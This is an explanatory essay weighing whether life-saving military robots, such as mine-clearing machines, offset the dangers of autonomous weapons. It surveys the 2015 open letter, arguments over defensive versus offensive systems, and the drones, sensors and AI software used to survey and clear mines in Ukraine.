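# Robotic mine clearance, defensive systems and the risks of autonomous weapons

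## The claim that life-saving robots balance dangerous ones

Military robots are machines used in war and its aftermath that sense their surroundings and act on them, with varying amounts of help from a human operator. Bomb-disposal teams use some to examine and defuse explosives, and engineers are building others to find landmines, which can kill and maim civilians long after a war has ended. Other machines defend against attacks already under way, such as the automatic guns on warships that shoot down incoming missiles. Related technology also allows a weapon to find, select and attack a person with no human decision at the moment of the strike.

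The offset claim is that the lives saved by helpful machines make up for the danger of lethal ones. Two people who accept it may believe quite different things, and showing that mine-clearing robots are very useful may do little to establish it.

Clearing mines and evacuating the wounded are protective uses of robots, meant to save lives without attacking anything. A gun that shoots down missiles is a defensive weapon, and it saves lives by firing. People disagree about whether weapons can be divided into stable "defensive" and "offensive" groups.

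### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Defense Department uses nearly these words in its directive on the subject, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, as long as they need no further input to choose a target and fire.

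A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense, however good its autopilot, because a person decides what to hit. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, has supervised autonomy: it tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself while the crew watches and can stop it. The standard example of full autonomy is the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters without anyone approving the particular target. The Harpy arguably met the Pentagon's definition from the start, according to a July 2026 Just Security analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

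These levels describe how people use a machine as much as how engineers built it. The American arms company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still decides whether to strike, as Just Security notes. A change of orders could therefore turn the same aircraft into an autonomous weapon.

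Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales and a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, thinks the search for an exact definition of them is a distraction. In *Written Evidence (AIW0026)*, given to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023, he pointed out that the UN treaties on nuclear weapons never define a nuclear weapon. He expected governments to settle on an informal line that permits today's fire-and-forget missiles and excludes weapons that run on their own for minutes, hours or days.

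Robots can clear mines for humanitarian purposes or help troops breach a minefield. Humanitarian clearance makes land safe for civilians to use. IMAS's *Glossary of mine action terms, definitions and abbreviations* (2019) sets the standard as the removal or destruction of all explosive ordnance in a specified area down to a specified depth. Military breaching opens a lane through a minefield quickly so that troops can advance, even if some mines remain. *5 Pillars of Mine Action*, a guide from UNMAS, the UN's mine-clearance service, gives its aim as "to breach minefields, not to clear them". Troops often breach a minefield in order to attack whoever is behind it, so a "mine-clearing robot" does not always serve a humanitarian purpose.

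### The open letter of 2015

Much of the public argument about these weapons goes back to a letter that AI researchers released on 28 July 2015 at one of their field's main conferences. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, had asked Walsh to help circulate it. The copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for a ban, gives an early count of 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) now shows a total of 34,378. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

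The signatories were mostly concerned with where an arms race would lead. They held that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, and that such a race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. Because autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, don't need scarce or expensive materials, every significant military could mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would eventually reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories thought the weapons ideal for assassination and for killing members of a chosen ethnic group. They also worried about their own profession, since a public backlash against AI weapons might deprive the world of some of the benefits of civilian AI.

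They granted that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties for the side that owns the machines, but worried that fewer casualties would make wars easier to start. They also wrote that AI can make battlefields safer in many ways "without creating new tools for killing people". They therefore ended by asking only for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Human control here means people's ability to understand, limit and stop a weapon's use of force, and governments still disagree about how much of it to require.

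The word "offensive" was deliberate. When a critic, the philosopher Jai Galliott, replied that navies already relied on the Phalanx, Walsh answered in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* that he and his colleagues "have nothing against defensive weapons". Galliott, he complained, had never addressed the letter's main point, which was the endpoint of the race. That October Walsh (2015), in *Why we should ban killer robots*, called the Phalanx a good thing, because nobody has time to make a decision about a supersonic missile. He wanted a ban to cover the Samsung sentry gun in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, which he described as able to kill anyone who steps into the zone from four kilometres away. (That gun guards a border, which gives some idea of why "offensive" has caused trouble.)

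The signatories were about right on timing. Their example of an autonomous weapon was an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who meet pre-set criteria, which is very different from a drone that homes on radar transmitters. In February 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly find, select and strike targets with no operator or radio link. Just Security judges that, on a natural reading of the US directive, the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but the country is reorganising its forces around uncrewed systems. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command in September 2026. Vincent (2026) also obtained a later memo, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare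 Command*, that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability. Hegseth also named Musk as a co-director of Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare. The appointment does not strictly contradict Musk's signature, since the letter left room for military AI that does not kill, but it shows how much circumstances have changed in eleven years. Treaty talks have continued throughout without producing a ban.

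### Mine clearance on both sides of the argument

Between 2015 and 2025, Walsh repeatedly distinguished mine clearance from the use of robots to kill. In his October 2015 article, he listed clearing minefields and carrying supplies down dangerous routes among the things military robots can properly do, and added, "But they shouldn't be used to kill." In a 2019 New York Times interview, republished by the NZ Herald, he explained the appeal of using robots by saying that if one goes into a minefield and gets blown up, "you get another robot". His evidence to the British inquiry included minefield robots among the "uncontroversial" uses. In UNSW's *AI Insider* (2025), he called mine clearing "a perfect task for an AI-powered robot", shortly before saying he worried that algorithms are taking over decisions about who lives and who dies.

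Walsh takes mine-clearing robots as evidence that a country can have the benefits of life-saving robots without autonomous weapons. He argues that even if an autonomous weapon would hit fewer bystanders than a human gunner, a person could choose the target and fire, and the machine could be limited to breaking off the attack if the target turns out not to be legitimate. This would keep most of the gain in accuracy while leaving a human to choose whom to attack.

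Sean Welsh, a writer on the ethics of military robots, starts from almost the same point but reaches a different conclusion. In a November 2017 article for The Conversation, he argued that military robots "are not all bad". He began with bomb disposal, which he said nobody objects to. He then discussed searching buildings room by room, where a robot could detect booby traps, which have killed many soldiers. He expected future versions to carry weapons and deal with ambushers as well. He also suggested that robots might guard safe havens for refugees against massacres like the one at Srebrenica. After these examples, he asked whether people should hand lethal decisions to machines, and answered that it is arguably right to let a robot do a lawful military job if it can do it more precisely and with less risk of error than a human.

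The purpose stays protective throughout Welsh's sequence, but the machine's task changes from handling a bomb to shooting a person. Accepting robotic bomb disposal therefore does not commit a reader to accepting the armed sentry, and Welsh does not claim that it does. His conclusion depends on the condition about precision, which he calls a "big technical 'if'", and bomb disposal does not help meet that condition.

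Both sides of this debate cite landmines as a precedent. Welsh uses them as a precedent for delegation. In 1864, Confederate mines killed several of General Sherman's men as they stormed Fort McAllister. No human chose those victims at the time, and Sherman had the enemy commander to dinner afterwards. Welsh argues that replacing a pressure plate with sensors and a computer does not change the basic moral choice. Walsh uses mines as a precedent for prohibition, because the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty banned the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines when armies already had huge numbers of them. In 2015 he put the number destroyed since then at 40 million.

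Walsh's position has support from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who evidently saw no need to weigh AI's use in demining against the case for banning autonomous weapons. He told the Security Council in September 2025 that AI could support demining, and in the same debate he renewed his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*.

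### Three things the claim could mean

The claim that life-saving robots balance dangerous ones might mean that military robots as a whole do more good than harm. If, for example, mine-clearing robots saved 1,000 lives a year and autonomous weapons killed 400 people who would otherwise have lived, the claim would be true, because the net effect would be 600 lives saved.

This does not show that anyone should have built the weapons. If the same governments could have had the mine-clearing robots alone, they would have saved all 1,000 people, and the weapons killed 400 people for no benefit. To justify the weapons by the lives saved, someone would have to show that more than 400 of the 1,000 rescues depended on building them. Walsh's minefield example challenges that claim. He can accept any total and still say that the rescues did not depend on the weapons.

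The claim might also mean that protective and defensive robots make the arms race between states less dangerous. Missile defences, for example, might leave an enemy with less to gain from a surprise attack. Whether this version is true depends on how rival governments behave, not on how many mines robots clear. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) summarises governments' views on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, without weighing them against each other. Several governments thought that AI could help to calm conflicts by giving a clearer picture of events, and the summary also mentions robots that dispose of unexploded ordnance in place of soldiers. Several feared an arms race, and faster operations that lead to miscalculation.

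### What a full offset argument needs

An argument strong enough to justify the weapons, and to answer the fear of an arms race as well, needs five premises.

1. The protective uses do a large amount of good.
2. That good depends on military robotics.
3. Producing it does not strengthen weapons.
4. It does not provoke rivals into building more of their own.
5. It makes sense to trade goods and harms of these kinds against one another.

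Weaker versions of the claim need fewer premises. A claim about totals does not require life-saving robots to depend on military robotics, though it must subtract any harm from better weapons and frightened rivals. A claim that protective robots calm the arms race hardly needs the premise about trading, because both sides of the comparison are risks of war.

Any comparison with the harm from dangerous robots must count only the good that life-saving robots add. Clearance lets families go home and farm, but deminers normally search with handheld detectors, as UNMAS explains, so most of what clearance achieves can't automatically be credited to robots.

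Life-saving robots may depend less on military work now than they once did. Welsh refused to sign the 2015 letter, and one reason he gave in *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* (2015) was that civilians owe a great deal to military research, from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking to the protocols that run the internet. But in Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018), he wrote that although the cutting edge of AI used to be military, most innovation is now civilian and armies mostly borrow it. If so, mine clearance may not need the military's help. Even where it does, relying on military robotics doesn't necessarily mean relying on autonomous weapons.

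The same Quillette essay describes almost all AI as dual use, meaning that it serves both combat and civilian or protective purposes. If so, protective work may also strengthen weapons. The more a mine-clearing robot owes to military engineering, the more reason there is to ask whether work on the robot also benefits weapons. Evidence that protective robots depend on military engineering can therefore count against the premise that weapons gain nothing from protective work.

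The open letter's argument about provocation has force. Its signatories thought that one major power's weapons programme would prompt the others to start their own. Welsh answers in the Quillette essay that arms races come from mistrust, old grievances and strategic rivalry, which a ban would leave in place. But if machines do so little to cause arms races, it is harder to see how protective machines could calm one.

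The premise about trading is different because no survey of minefields could settle it. In the 2019 interview, Walsh objected that "you can't have machines deciding whether humans live or die". This can be read as describing a harm, perhaps a very serious one, that clearing enough land might outweigh. It can also be read as a prohibition, in which case the amount of land cleared is irrelevant.

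## Telling defensive, offensive and protective systems apart

The signatories of the 2015 letter wanted to ban offensive autonomous weapons and leave defensive ones alone, but they gave no rule for telling them apart. When people argue about a particular machine, they usually appeal to the answer to one of five questions:

1. Does it attack objects or people?
2. Where does it sit?
3. Who starts the violence?
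4. What does its user intend?
5. What does it free its owner to do next?

The answers mostly agree for a gun that protects a ship from missiles, which may be why both sides of the debate keep citing it, but they don't for most other machines.

### Five ways to draw the line

Attacking an object is usually easier to justify than attacking a person. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), points out that a machine can search for the distinctive features of a type of vehicle, and that some targets, such as incoming missiles, have nobody in them. People are harder to classify. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, describes robotic sentry guns that resemble ships' anti-missile guns but usually fire at people. They recognise people by heat and movement, so they can't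 tell a soldier from a civilian. The Phalanx, one of the ships' guns, can engage fast attack boats as well as missiles. Its land-based relative, the Centurion, can engage only incoming projectiles. SIPRI thinks this is mainly because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is higher on land.

A weapon's location limits whom it can reach. Armin Krishnan, a security scholar at East Carolina University, argues in E-International Relations that automated air defences and "smart" mines cannot be used offensively because they lack mobility and endurance and recognise only a narrow set of targets. They also tend to operate where there are few civilians, such as closed borders and the high seas. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* similarly describes existing sensor-triggered weapons as mostly defensive and often fixed in place beside their operators. But a ship can carry a fixed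 gun to another country's coast.

The ship's gun fires only at things already heading for the ship, which leaves little doubt about who attacked. In other cases, who counts as the attacker depends on how far back one looks. An interceptor drone, which destroys other drones in flight, responds to an attack even if its owner started the war. A weapon's user may also be mistaken about being under attack. SIPRI recounts that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed they were defending themselves.

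In *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, written for the Swiss defence ministry's technology centre, Christen, Burri and colleagues (2017) ask whether a robot's designers intended it to be able to harm people or destroy objects. One of their examples is a guard robot that mainly protects a building but can use force on an intruder who ignores several warnings. They hold that its design can include an intention to harm, and they treat a weapon on board as a clear sign of that intention. In their schema, possible misuse counts only if it is reasonably foreseeable, and a robot that passes from the army to the police needs a new assessment.

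This schema separates protective robots from weapons better than it separates defensive weapons from offensive ones. A ship's gun and an attack drone are both built to destroy things. (Taken literally, that description also fits a robot that blows up mines.) Telling defence from offence depends on what the user is trying to achieve, and governments rarely describe their own aims as aggressive.

A worried neighbouring state would probably care most about what a system lets its owner do next. Some tanks carry devices that shoot down incoming anti-tank missiles and rockets. SIPRI notes that tanks with these devices need less heavy armour, which can make them easier to manoeuvre and deploy. Israeli forces used one such device, Trophy, in Gaza in 2014 and reported losing far fewer armoured vehicles than in Lebanon in 2006, though the two wars were quite different. Trophy can also calculate where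 the shot came from. It is meant to protect the crew, but that protection also lets them attack with less fear.

### Six hard cases

The table below applies the five questions to six systems. A system "passes" a question if the answer points towards a defensive or protective use, and "fails" if it points towards an offensive one. The border drone is a Harpy, the radar-hunting drone described earlier. South Korea, which has a dangerous border to guard, bought 100 of them in 1997, according to the campaign group Korea Peace Now (2020).

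| System | What it attacks | Where it sits | Who starts the violence | What the user intends | What it frees the owner to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's anti-missile gun | Passes: mostly missiles | Passes: on the ship it protects | Passes: the missile comes first | Passes: save the ship | Unclear: the ship can sail closer to an enemy |
| SGR-A1 sentry gun | Fails: people | Passes: a fixed post | Unclear: an intruder may not be an attacker | Passes: guard a border | Unclear: guards can go elsewhere |
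| Anti-personnel mine | Fails: people | Passes: it cannot move | Fails: the victim may have attacked nobody | Usually passes: hold ground | Unclear: fewer troops can hold the line |
| Interceptor drone | Passes: other drones | Unclear: it flies out to meet them | Passes: the attacking drone comes first | Passes: protect people below | Unclear: the owner has less to fear from retaliation |
| Attack drone guarding a border | Unclear: radars, perhaps with crews | Fails: it can cross the border | Fails: the enemy may only have switched on a radar | Passes: guard a border | Fails: aircraft can follow it |
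| Mine-clearing robot leading an assault | Passes: mines | Fails: it enters enemy-held ground | Unclear: its side may be retaking its own land | Fails: help an attack | Fails: troops can advance |

No system passes on all five questions. Almost all of them pass on intention, so that question is little help in telling them apart. None clearly passes on what it frees its owner to do, because any worthwhile protection, even a helmet, gives its owner more freedom to act. That question matters for how rivals react, but it can't be used to divide machines into two groups.

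Sentry guns and mines meet the location test for a defensive system, because they are fixed and can attack only people who come to them. They fail the target test, because they can kill those people, who may not be soldiers. The mine-clearing robot gets the opposite results. It attacks no one, but it may be the reason an attack succeeds.

The Harpy is hard to classify partly because it attacks radars, which are objects but often have people beside them. SIPRI notes that drones of this kind, which circle over an area until they find a target, can carry out both offensive and defensive missions. Destroying an enemy's air-defence radars can keep that enemy from shooting down aircraft, whether they are repelling an invasion or taking part in one.

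### What the Korean sentry gun actually did

The SGR-A1 is a standard example of a killer robot, but the evidence that anyone used it as one is poor. Walsh wrote that it was in the Korean demilitarised zone, and in his reply to Galliott in The Conversation, he wrote that its automatic mode would spare only people who unambiguously raised their hands.

SIPRI's account is very different. The gun reportedly could only alert an operator to someone's presence. The operator then took control, warned the person over a speaker and decided whether to fire. Each gun needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. SIPRI also states that South Korea never fielded it in the demilitarised zone. The reason given is that the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there, which is weaker evidence than an inspection would be. The South Korean army tried the gun out in Afghanistan and Iraq and had retired it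 by 2017.

Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, used the same gun to defend autonomous weapons, arguing that such a machine makes war less likely in some circumstances. But he also found the reports about it contradictory. In a passage reprinted by Stanford CIS, a university centre, he concluded that "we cannot be sure that the SGR-A1 has an autonomous function". He added that neither Samsung nor South Korea could admit to such a function if it existed, which makes their denials hard to assess. SIPRI's account is later and more detailed, and on balance the SGR-A1 was probably a remote-controlled gun with a camera for detecting targets.

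A rival South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, is better documented. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to carry out every step by itself, including challenging intruders aloud. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. According to the company, all users had chosen that mode when SIPRI wrote about the gun. The gun kept its fully autonomous mode, so whether it was an autonomous weapon depended on which mode the user selected.

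### Galliott, Walsh and Simpson

Jai Galliott, a former supporter of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, answered the open letter two days after its release in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015). He argued that no robot kills without human involvement, since people program it and commanders decide to use it, and that weapons of the kind the signatories wanted to ban already exist. He said the signatories really feared sentient robots, which he said would never exist. He also argued that UN bans are nearly useless because "bad guys" ignore them.

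Galliott's example of an existing weapon was the Australian navy's close-in guns, which Walsh called Phalanx in his reply. Galliott thought nobody objected to these guns because navies use them against objects approaching in a hostile way far out at sea, where the risk of killing an innocent civilian is "virtually nil".

In response, Walsh cited the SGR-A1 as proof that robots can kill without human intervention. He set the Phalanx aside as defensive, and added that governments could ban weapons that already existed, as they had with anti-personnel mines. The letter did not mention sentience. He said that bans on biological weapons and blinding lasers had worked, and that stigma had limited a weapon's use even where states had breached the ban or refused to join it.

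Walsh is clearly right about sentience. When they discussed human involvement, Galliott meant responsibility for the weapon, while Walsh meant control at the moment of firing. They agreed about the guns more than either acknowledged. Galliott accepted the guns because of where they operate and what they respond to, and Walsh would need the same kind of reasons to call them defensive. Galliott thought existing laws could confine autonomous weapons to such narrow circumstances, while Walsh wanted a new prohibition.

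Tom Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marines commando, argued in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* that there is no relevant distinction between offensive and defensive killer robots. He imagined an attack by hundreds of small, coordinated weapons. "Defending against swarms will require your own swarm," he wrote, and whether the defender's software looks for machines or for people is "a matter of detail".

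Simpson's premise about swarms may be too strong, since a defender might jam an attacking swarm's navigation or communications instead. Lundgren and Wood expect weapons designed to counter uncrewed systems to rely increasingly on electronic warfare. Even if Simpson is right that the best defence is a swarm of interceptors, a relevant distinction can remain. Just as an ambulance and a troop carrier can share a chassis but serve different purposes, two swarms built from the same parts differ in an important way if one destroys drones and the other hunts people.

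Reprogramming an interceptor to attack people is also technically harder than Simpson implies, at least for an army that cares about the law. Lundgren and Wood note that software identifies vehicles more reliably than it tells combatants from civilians. An interceptor with new software might find people easily but be unable to distinguish those it may lawfully attack. This limitation would not stop an attacker who is willing to kill civilians.

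Walsh had granted much of Simpson's premise. In his article in The Conversation launching the letter, he wrote that "only a few lines of code" would turn a self-driving car into an offensive weapon. But he drew the opposite conclusion, because he expected a ban to work through stigma and sanctions even if the technology still existed. He pointed out that no arms manufacturer sells blinding lasers, even though they use the same technology as the lasers that correct eyesight.

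Simpson's argument works better as a warning about treaties. In the same article, Walsh said that armies could still use "any defensive technologies they like". If those include swarms of interceptors, a government could build thousands of them within the rules and keep other software in reserve. A rival that counted the drones still wouldn't know how their owner would use them. Simpson's other argument doesn't depend on the hardware. He said a country should give up a weapon only if its enemies will too, and nobody can be sure of that with weapons simple enough to build in a basement. He therefore wanted arms control and regulation, but not a self-imposed ban.

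Some campaigners later dropped the word "offensive". In 2017 more than 100 heads of robotics and AI companies signed a new letter, which warned of the dangers but proposed no particular remedy. An article in The Cipher Brief that year took this as a sign that the signatories did not agree on a solution. It argued that qualifiers such as "offensive" raise new problems of definition, and that a ban without them might stop law-abiding countries from automating their defences. Governments have not settled on a solution either, and in November 2026 US and Russian opposition kept a UN conference from agreeing a mandate for a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

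### The mine as a simple autonomous weapon

Once a soldier has placed it, an anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes near. Lundgren and Wood observe that the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is the standard one, is broad enough to include landmines. Christen and colleagues note that people sometimes regard mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, but exclude mines from their own schema. They argue that a mine is not a robot, that its explosion is a simple automated response, and that the decision that matters is the operator's choice of where to put it. They add that a weapon outside the schema can still pose serious ethical problems.

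Christen and colleagues' argument about the operator has some force, because whoever lays a mine decides roughly who will be at risk. But a captain who switches on a ship's gun also decides where the gun will be, and they don't treat that as a reason to call the gun non-autonomous. The better reason for leaving mines out is that a pressure plate hardly "selects" anything, since it responds only to weight, and a child may be heavy enough to set it off. Under the definition of autonomous weapons used here, a mine is a borderline case because it involves very little machine judgement and no human judgement at the moment of attack.

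Armies usually class mines as defensive because mines can't advance on anyone and soldiers often lay them to protect a position. But a mine reacts to any footstep, including that of someone who is only walking across a field. A ship's gun is also reactive, but it responds to an object whose speed and course are good evidence of hostility.

Intention and location become less reliable guides over time. The soldier who laid a mine may have meant to stop an invasion, but twenty years later the invasion is over and the front line is a farm. The mine is still in a place that once seemed reassuring because civilians were absent, but they have since come back. The soldier's intention is no longer a guide to whom the mine will hurt. A ship's crew can switch off their gun when the danger has passed, but the only way to make an old minefield safe is to go in and clear it. A weapon can therefore be defensive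 when an army lays it and still kill civilians for decades without anyone misusing it.

### Sorting uses and sorting targets

The uses of machines are easier to classify as defensive, offensive or protective than the machines themselves. Lundgren and Wood give the example of a household hammer, which can be lethal or harmless depending on how someone uses it. They would say that an insurgent who rams a self-driving car into the gates of a military base is using it as an autonomous weapon, but that this does not make the car an autonomous weapon. The same reasoning applies to a mine-clearing robot, which is protective when used on a farm but part of an attack when used in an assault.

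The distinction between uses is sound, but it is hard to enforce because uses can change quickly. Lundgren and Wood give the example of armed drones on a reconnaissance flight whose operators find the enemy and switch them to strike mode. They conclude that the purpose of a mission should not decide whether a drone is an autonomous weapon, since the same drone would then stop being one during reconnaissance. Inspectors who examine a machine also can't tell what it will be ordered to do later. Engineers can build some limits into the machine, such as making a gun engage only incoming projectiles, but a determined owner may be able to remove them.

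It is usually easier to tell whether a weapon attacks people or objects than whether it is offensive or defensive. One can often identify the type of target from what the weapon's sensors search for, without first deciding who started the war. Governments drew a similar line in the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits mines designed to be set off by people but not those designed to be set off by vehicles. The ban on anti-personnel mines applies even when an army lays them in self-defence.

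Limiting autonomous attacks to objects does not protect the people inside them. A missile that searches only for warships may kill a hundred sailors, far more than a sentry gun is likely to. A stricter rule would permit autonomous attacks only on uncrewed objects, such as missiles and drones. The Phalanx could then fire at a missile without a human decision, but not at a crewed boat. Even then, as Lundgren and Wood point out, debris from a successful interception can fall on inhabited areas.

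A clear distinction can also be drawn in the wrong place. A sentry gun that shoots at invading soldiers attacks people, but it may do so in a just defence, and if Velez-Green is right about deterrence, it might even prevent the invasion. The device that protects a tank attacks only missiles and rockets, but it may help the tank reach the people its crew intends to attack.

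## How drones, AI and machines clear mines

A robot clearing mines from a farm is protective by almost any test. How much it contributes to making the farm safe depends on which parts of the job it does, and most of the job is finding out where the mines are and aren't. In *Deminers race to keep up with military technology* (2026), de Bray reports that Paul Heslop, who runs UNMAS's work in Ukraine, said the goal of humanitarian clearance "is not necessarily to clear the mines" but to show that people can use the land.

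Deminers spend most of their time searching ground that contains no explosives. Between 2022 and 2025, survey teams from Norwegian People's Aid (NPA), a charity that clears mines, covered more than 1.1 billion square metres of Ukraine and marked about 51 million, less than 5 per cent, as hazardous. By March 2026, NPA had released nearly 24 million square metres of hazardous land for use. It had removed about 3,400 mines and other explosive items, or roughly one for every football pitch-sized area released, according to Htut's *AI and Non-Technical Survey*.

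### One field, from suspicion to release

Suppose soldiers fought across a wheat field in 2022 and the farmer has been afraid to plough it since. Ukraine's national mine action centre assigns the village to an operator. Mine Action Review's *Clearing CMR 2026 Ukraine* (2026) lists the army, the emergency services, charities and private companies among the operators. Software can help officials decide which fields to clear first. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to use a digital system in 2026 that prioritises farmland, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s demining just got smarter* (2026).

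The work starts with a non-technical survey, in which nobody enters the suspect ground. The team interviews the farmer, checks records of accidents and looks for any minefield maps that soldiers left behind. It usually also flies a drone over the field to take overlapping photographs, which software stitches into a single map. If the team finds direct evidence, such as a visible mine or the crater from an explosion, it records a "confirmed hazardous area". If it has only indirect evidence, such as trenches or second-hand stories, it records a "suspected hazardous area", which is usually much larger, for safety. If it finds neither, it recommends taking the site off the national database. UN Ukraine's *Ukraine Is Changing the Future of Mine Action* warns against treating all of this land alike, since only some of it needs clearing. (The figure of about a quarter of Ukraine, which often appears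 in the news, refers to land that might be contaminated.)

The next step is a technical survey, in which people, animals or machines enter the field to find the edges of the minefield. Deminers may open lanes with metal detectors, or a handler may lead a dog trained to smell explosives. The charity APOPO is best known for training giant pouched rats, which are too light to set off most mines, to do the same job. It also works with dogs in Ukraine, and Counter-IED Report's *Ukraine is riddled with land mines, drones and Ai can help* notes a Flemish grant of one million euros for that work in November 2026.

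Clearance is the slowest step. Htut estimates that a non-technical survey takes hours or days, a technical survey weeks to months, and full clearance months to years. A machine often goes first to cut the vegetation and set off any explosives it can. Deminers then search the ground in lanes, dig carefully at every signal and usually destroy what they find on the spot. Near the village of Myrotske in April 2026, a dozen deminers moved forward in rows, sweeping their detectors in unison, according to Reuters' *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines*.

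Inspectors then recheck some of the cleared ground, and if they find a mine, the team has to search again. Finally the operator hands over the land with a record of what it cleared and to what depth. The farmer may still refuse to drive a tractor onto it. Heslop suggests that once sensors have shown a field to be free of mines, a team could drag a heavy roller across it in front of the farmer, mainly for reassurance.

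The most autonomous parts of this process are the drone's flight and the software's first pass through the photographs. People decide what counts as evidence, where the boundary runs and when the field is safe.

### What each sensor detects, and what defeats it

A colour camera is cheap and light enough for almost any drone, but it can only record what is on the surface. Cameras are more useful in Ukraine than in many older minefields, because artillery, rockets and drones now lay most of the mines there, and many of those stay on the surface. Grass and shadows can still hide mines on the surface, and stones can look like them.

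A thermal camera can show a mine as a lighter or darker patch because the mine warms and cools at a different rate from the soil around it. The patch fades when the two reach the same temperature, which tends to happen in the morning and again in the evening. To study this, Gallagher and Oughton (2025), in *AMLID*, photographed 21 types of inert mine, all lying on the surface at one site in Kansas. They took the pictures in January and May, at three times of day, with ground temperatures from about −11°C to 34°C. Their colour camera recorded about 24 times as many pixels as their thermal one, so they blended the two pictures in 11 different proportions. They expect the best blend to change with the season, the hour and the soil.

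An ordinary colour camera records three broad bands of light, while a hyperspectral camera records hundreds of narrow ones. Green plastic and green leaves may look identical to a person but reflect different amounts of light in some of those bands. A hyperspectral camera cannot detect a mine covered by soil or leaves. Small mines are also hard to detect because they may fill only a few dozen pixels.

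Sensors for buried mines mostly look for metal. A magnetometer measures the small distortions that iron and steel cause in the Earth's magnetic field. Ukraine's defence ministry has trained specialists to fly them on drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine trains demining specialists to use unique drone-mounted magnetometers*. A handheld metal detector produces a changing magnetic field of its own, which drives small electric currents in any nearby metal, and then picks up the field from those currents. Both have trouble with plastic mines, which Gallagher and Oughton say now predominate among newer types. Old battlefields cause the opposite problem, because shelling has scattered thousands of metal fragments over them. An operator who turns up the sensitivity to find plastic mines with a little metal in them will also dig up a great deal of shrapnel. (Some new mines can also explode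 in response to the detector's own magnetic field.)

Ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses into the soil and records the echoes. An echo comes back wherever the electrical properties of the ground change, so radar can detect a plastic casing with no metal in it. But roots, stones and air pockets also produce echoes, and wet clay absorbs the pulses. The antenna works best close to the ground, which is difficult for a drone flying over crops.

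A newer kind of detector detects the explosive itself. The HALO Trust, the largest mine-clearance charity, has developed one with the Australian company MRead. It uses magnetic resonance, in which a radio pulse makes the atoms in an explosive give off a faint signal. Deminers tried it in Angola in 2024, and the trust planned further field trials for 2026. If it proves reliable, deminers could leave the shrapnel in the ground.

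### Flails, tillers, rollers and arms

A flail is a spinning shaft with chains that beat the ground hard enough to set off mines or smash them. A tiller is a rotating drum with teeth that grinds up the soil and whatever is in it. Rollers are heavy wheels that press on the ground as a vehicle would. A roller can pass over a mine without setting it off if the mine lies in a dip or has a worn fuse, and a flail can throw a mine aside or break it open without destroying the explosive. Steep, rocky or wooded ground keeps most of these machines out.

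Demining machines are fast where they can work. The DOK-ING MV-10, a remote-controlled machine from Croatia, processes up to 4,000 square metres an hour, according to UNITED24 Media, so it could cover a football pitch in about two hours. That rate doesn't include the search afterwards. According to Icarus Complex Magazine, one Ukrainian company sends remote-controlled Bozena machines through the vegetation first because they can survive a nine-kilogram anti-tank mine. People with metal detectors then search the same ground before anyone counts it as safe.

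Heavy earth-moving machines can process soil that is full of explosives. At a HALO site north of Kyiv, Reuters saw an operator steer a large digger with a joystick from a portable steel cage a few metres away. He wore virtual-reality glasses while the digger scooped up earth and fed it into a grinder. Smaller robots have arms for picking up a device or placing a charge beside it, and HALO has robots that clear tripwires.

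Nearly all of these machines protect people by keeping them away from the blast, which requires a radio link and thick steel but very little AI.

### How much AI helped in a Ukrainian survey

SpotlightAI, a program from the American company Safe Pro Group, marks suspected mines and other explosives in drone photographs and records their coordinates. A person then confirms each mark, labels it as suspect or removes it. NPA began using the program in Ukraine in December 2023. Before that, its staff searched the photographs by eye, one frame at a time.

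Htut, who advises NPA on innovation, studied the results in two ways, first by looking at trends between November 2023 and February 2025. Over about a year, after staff had finished training, NPA used SpotlightAI on 13.4 per cent of the sites it surveyed. Those sites accounted for 76.4 per cent of the land it confirmed as hazardous.

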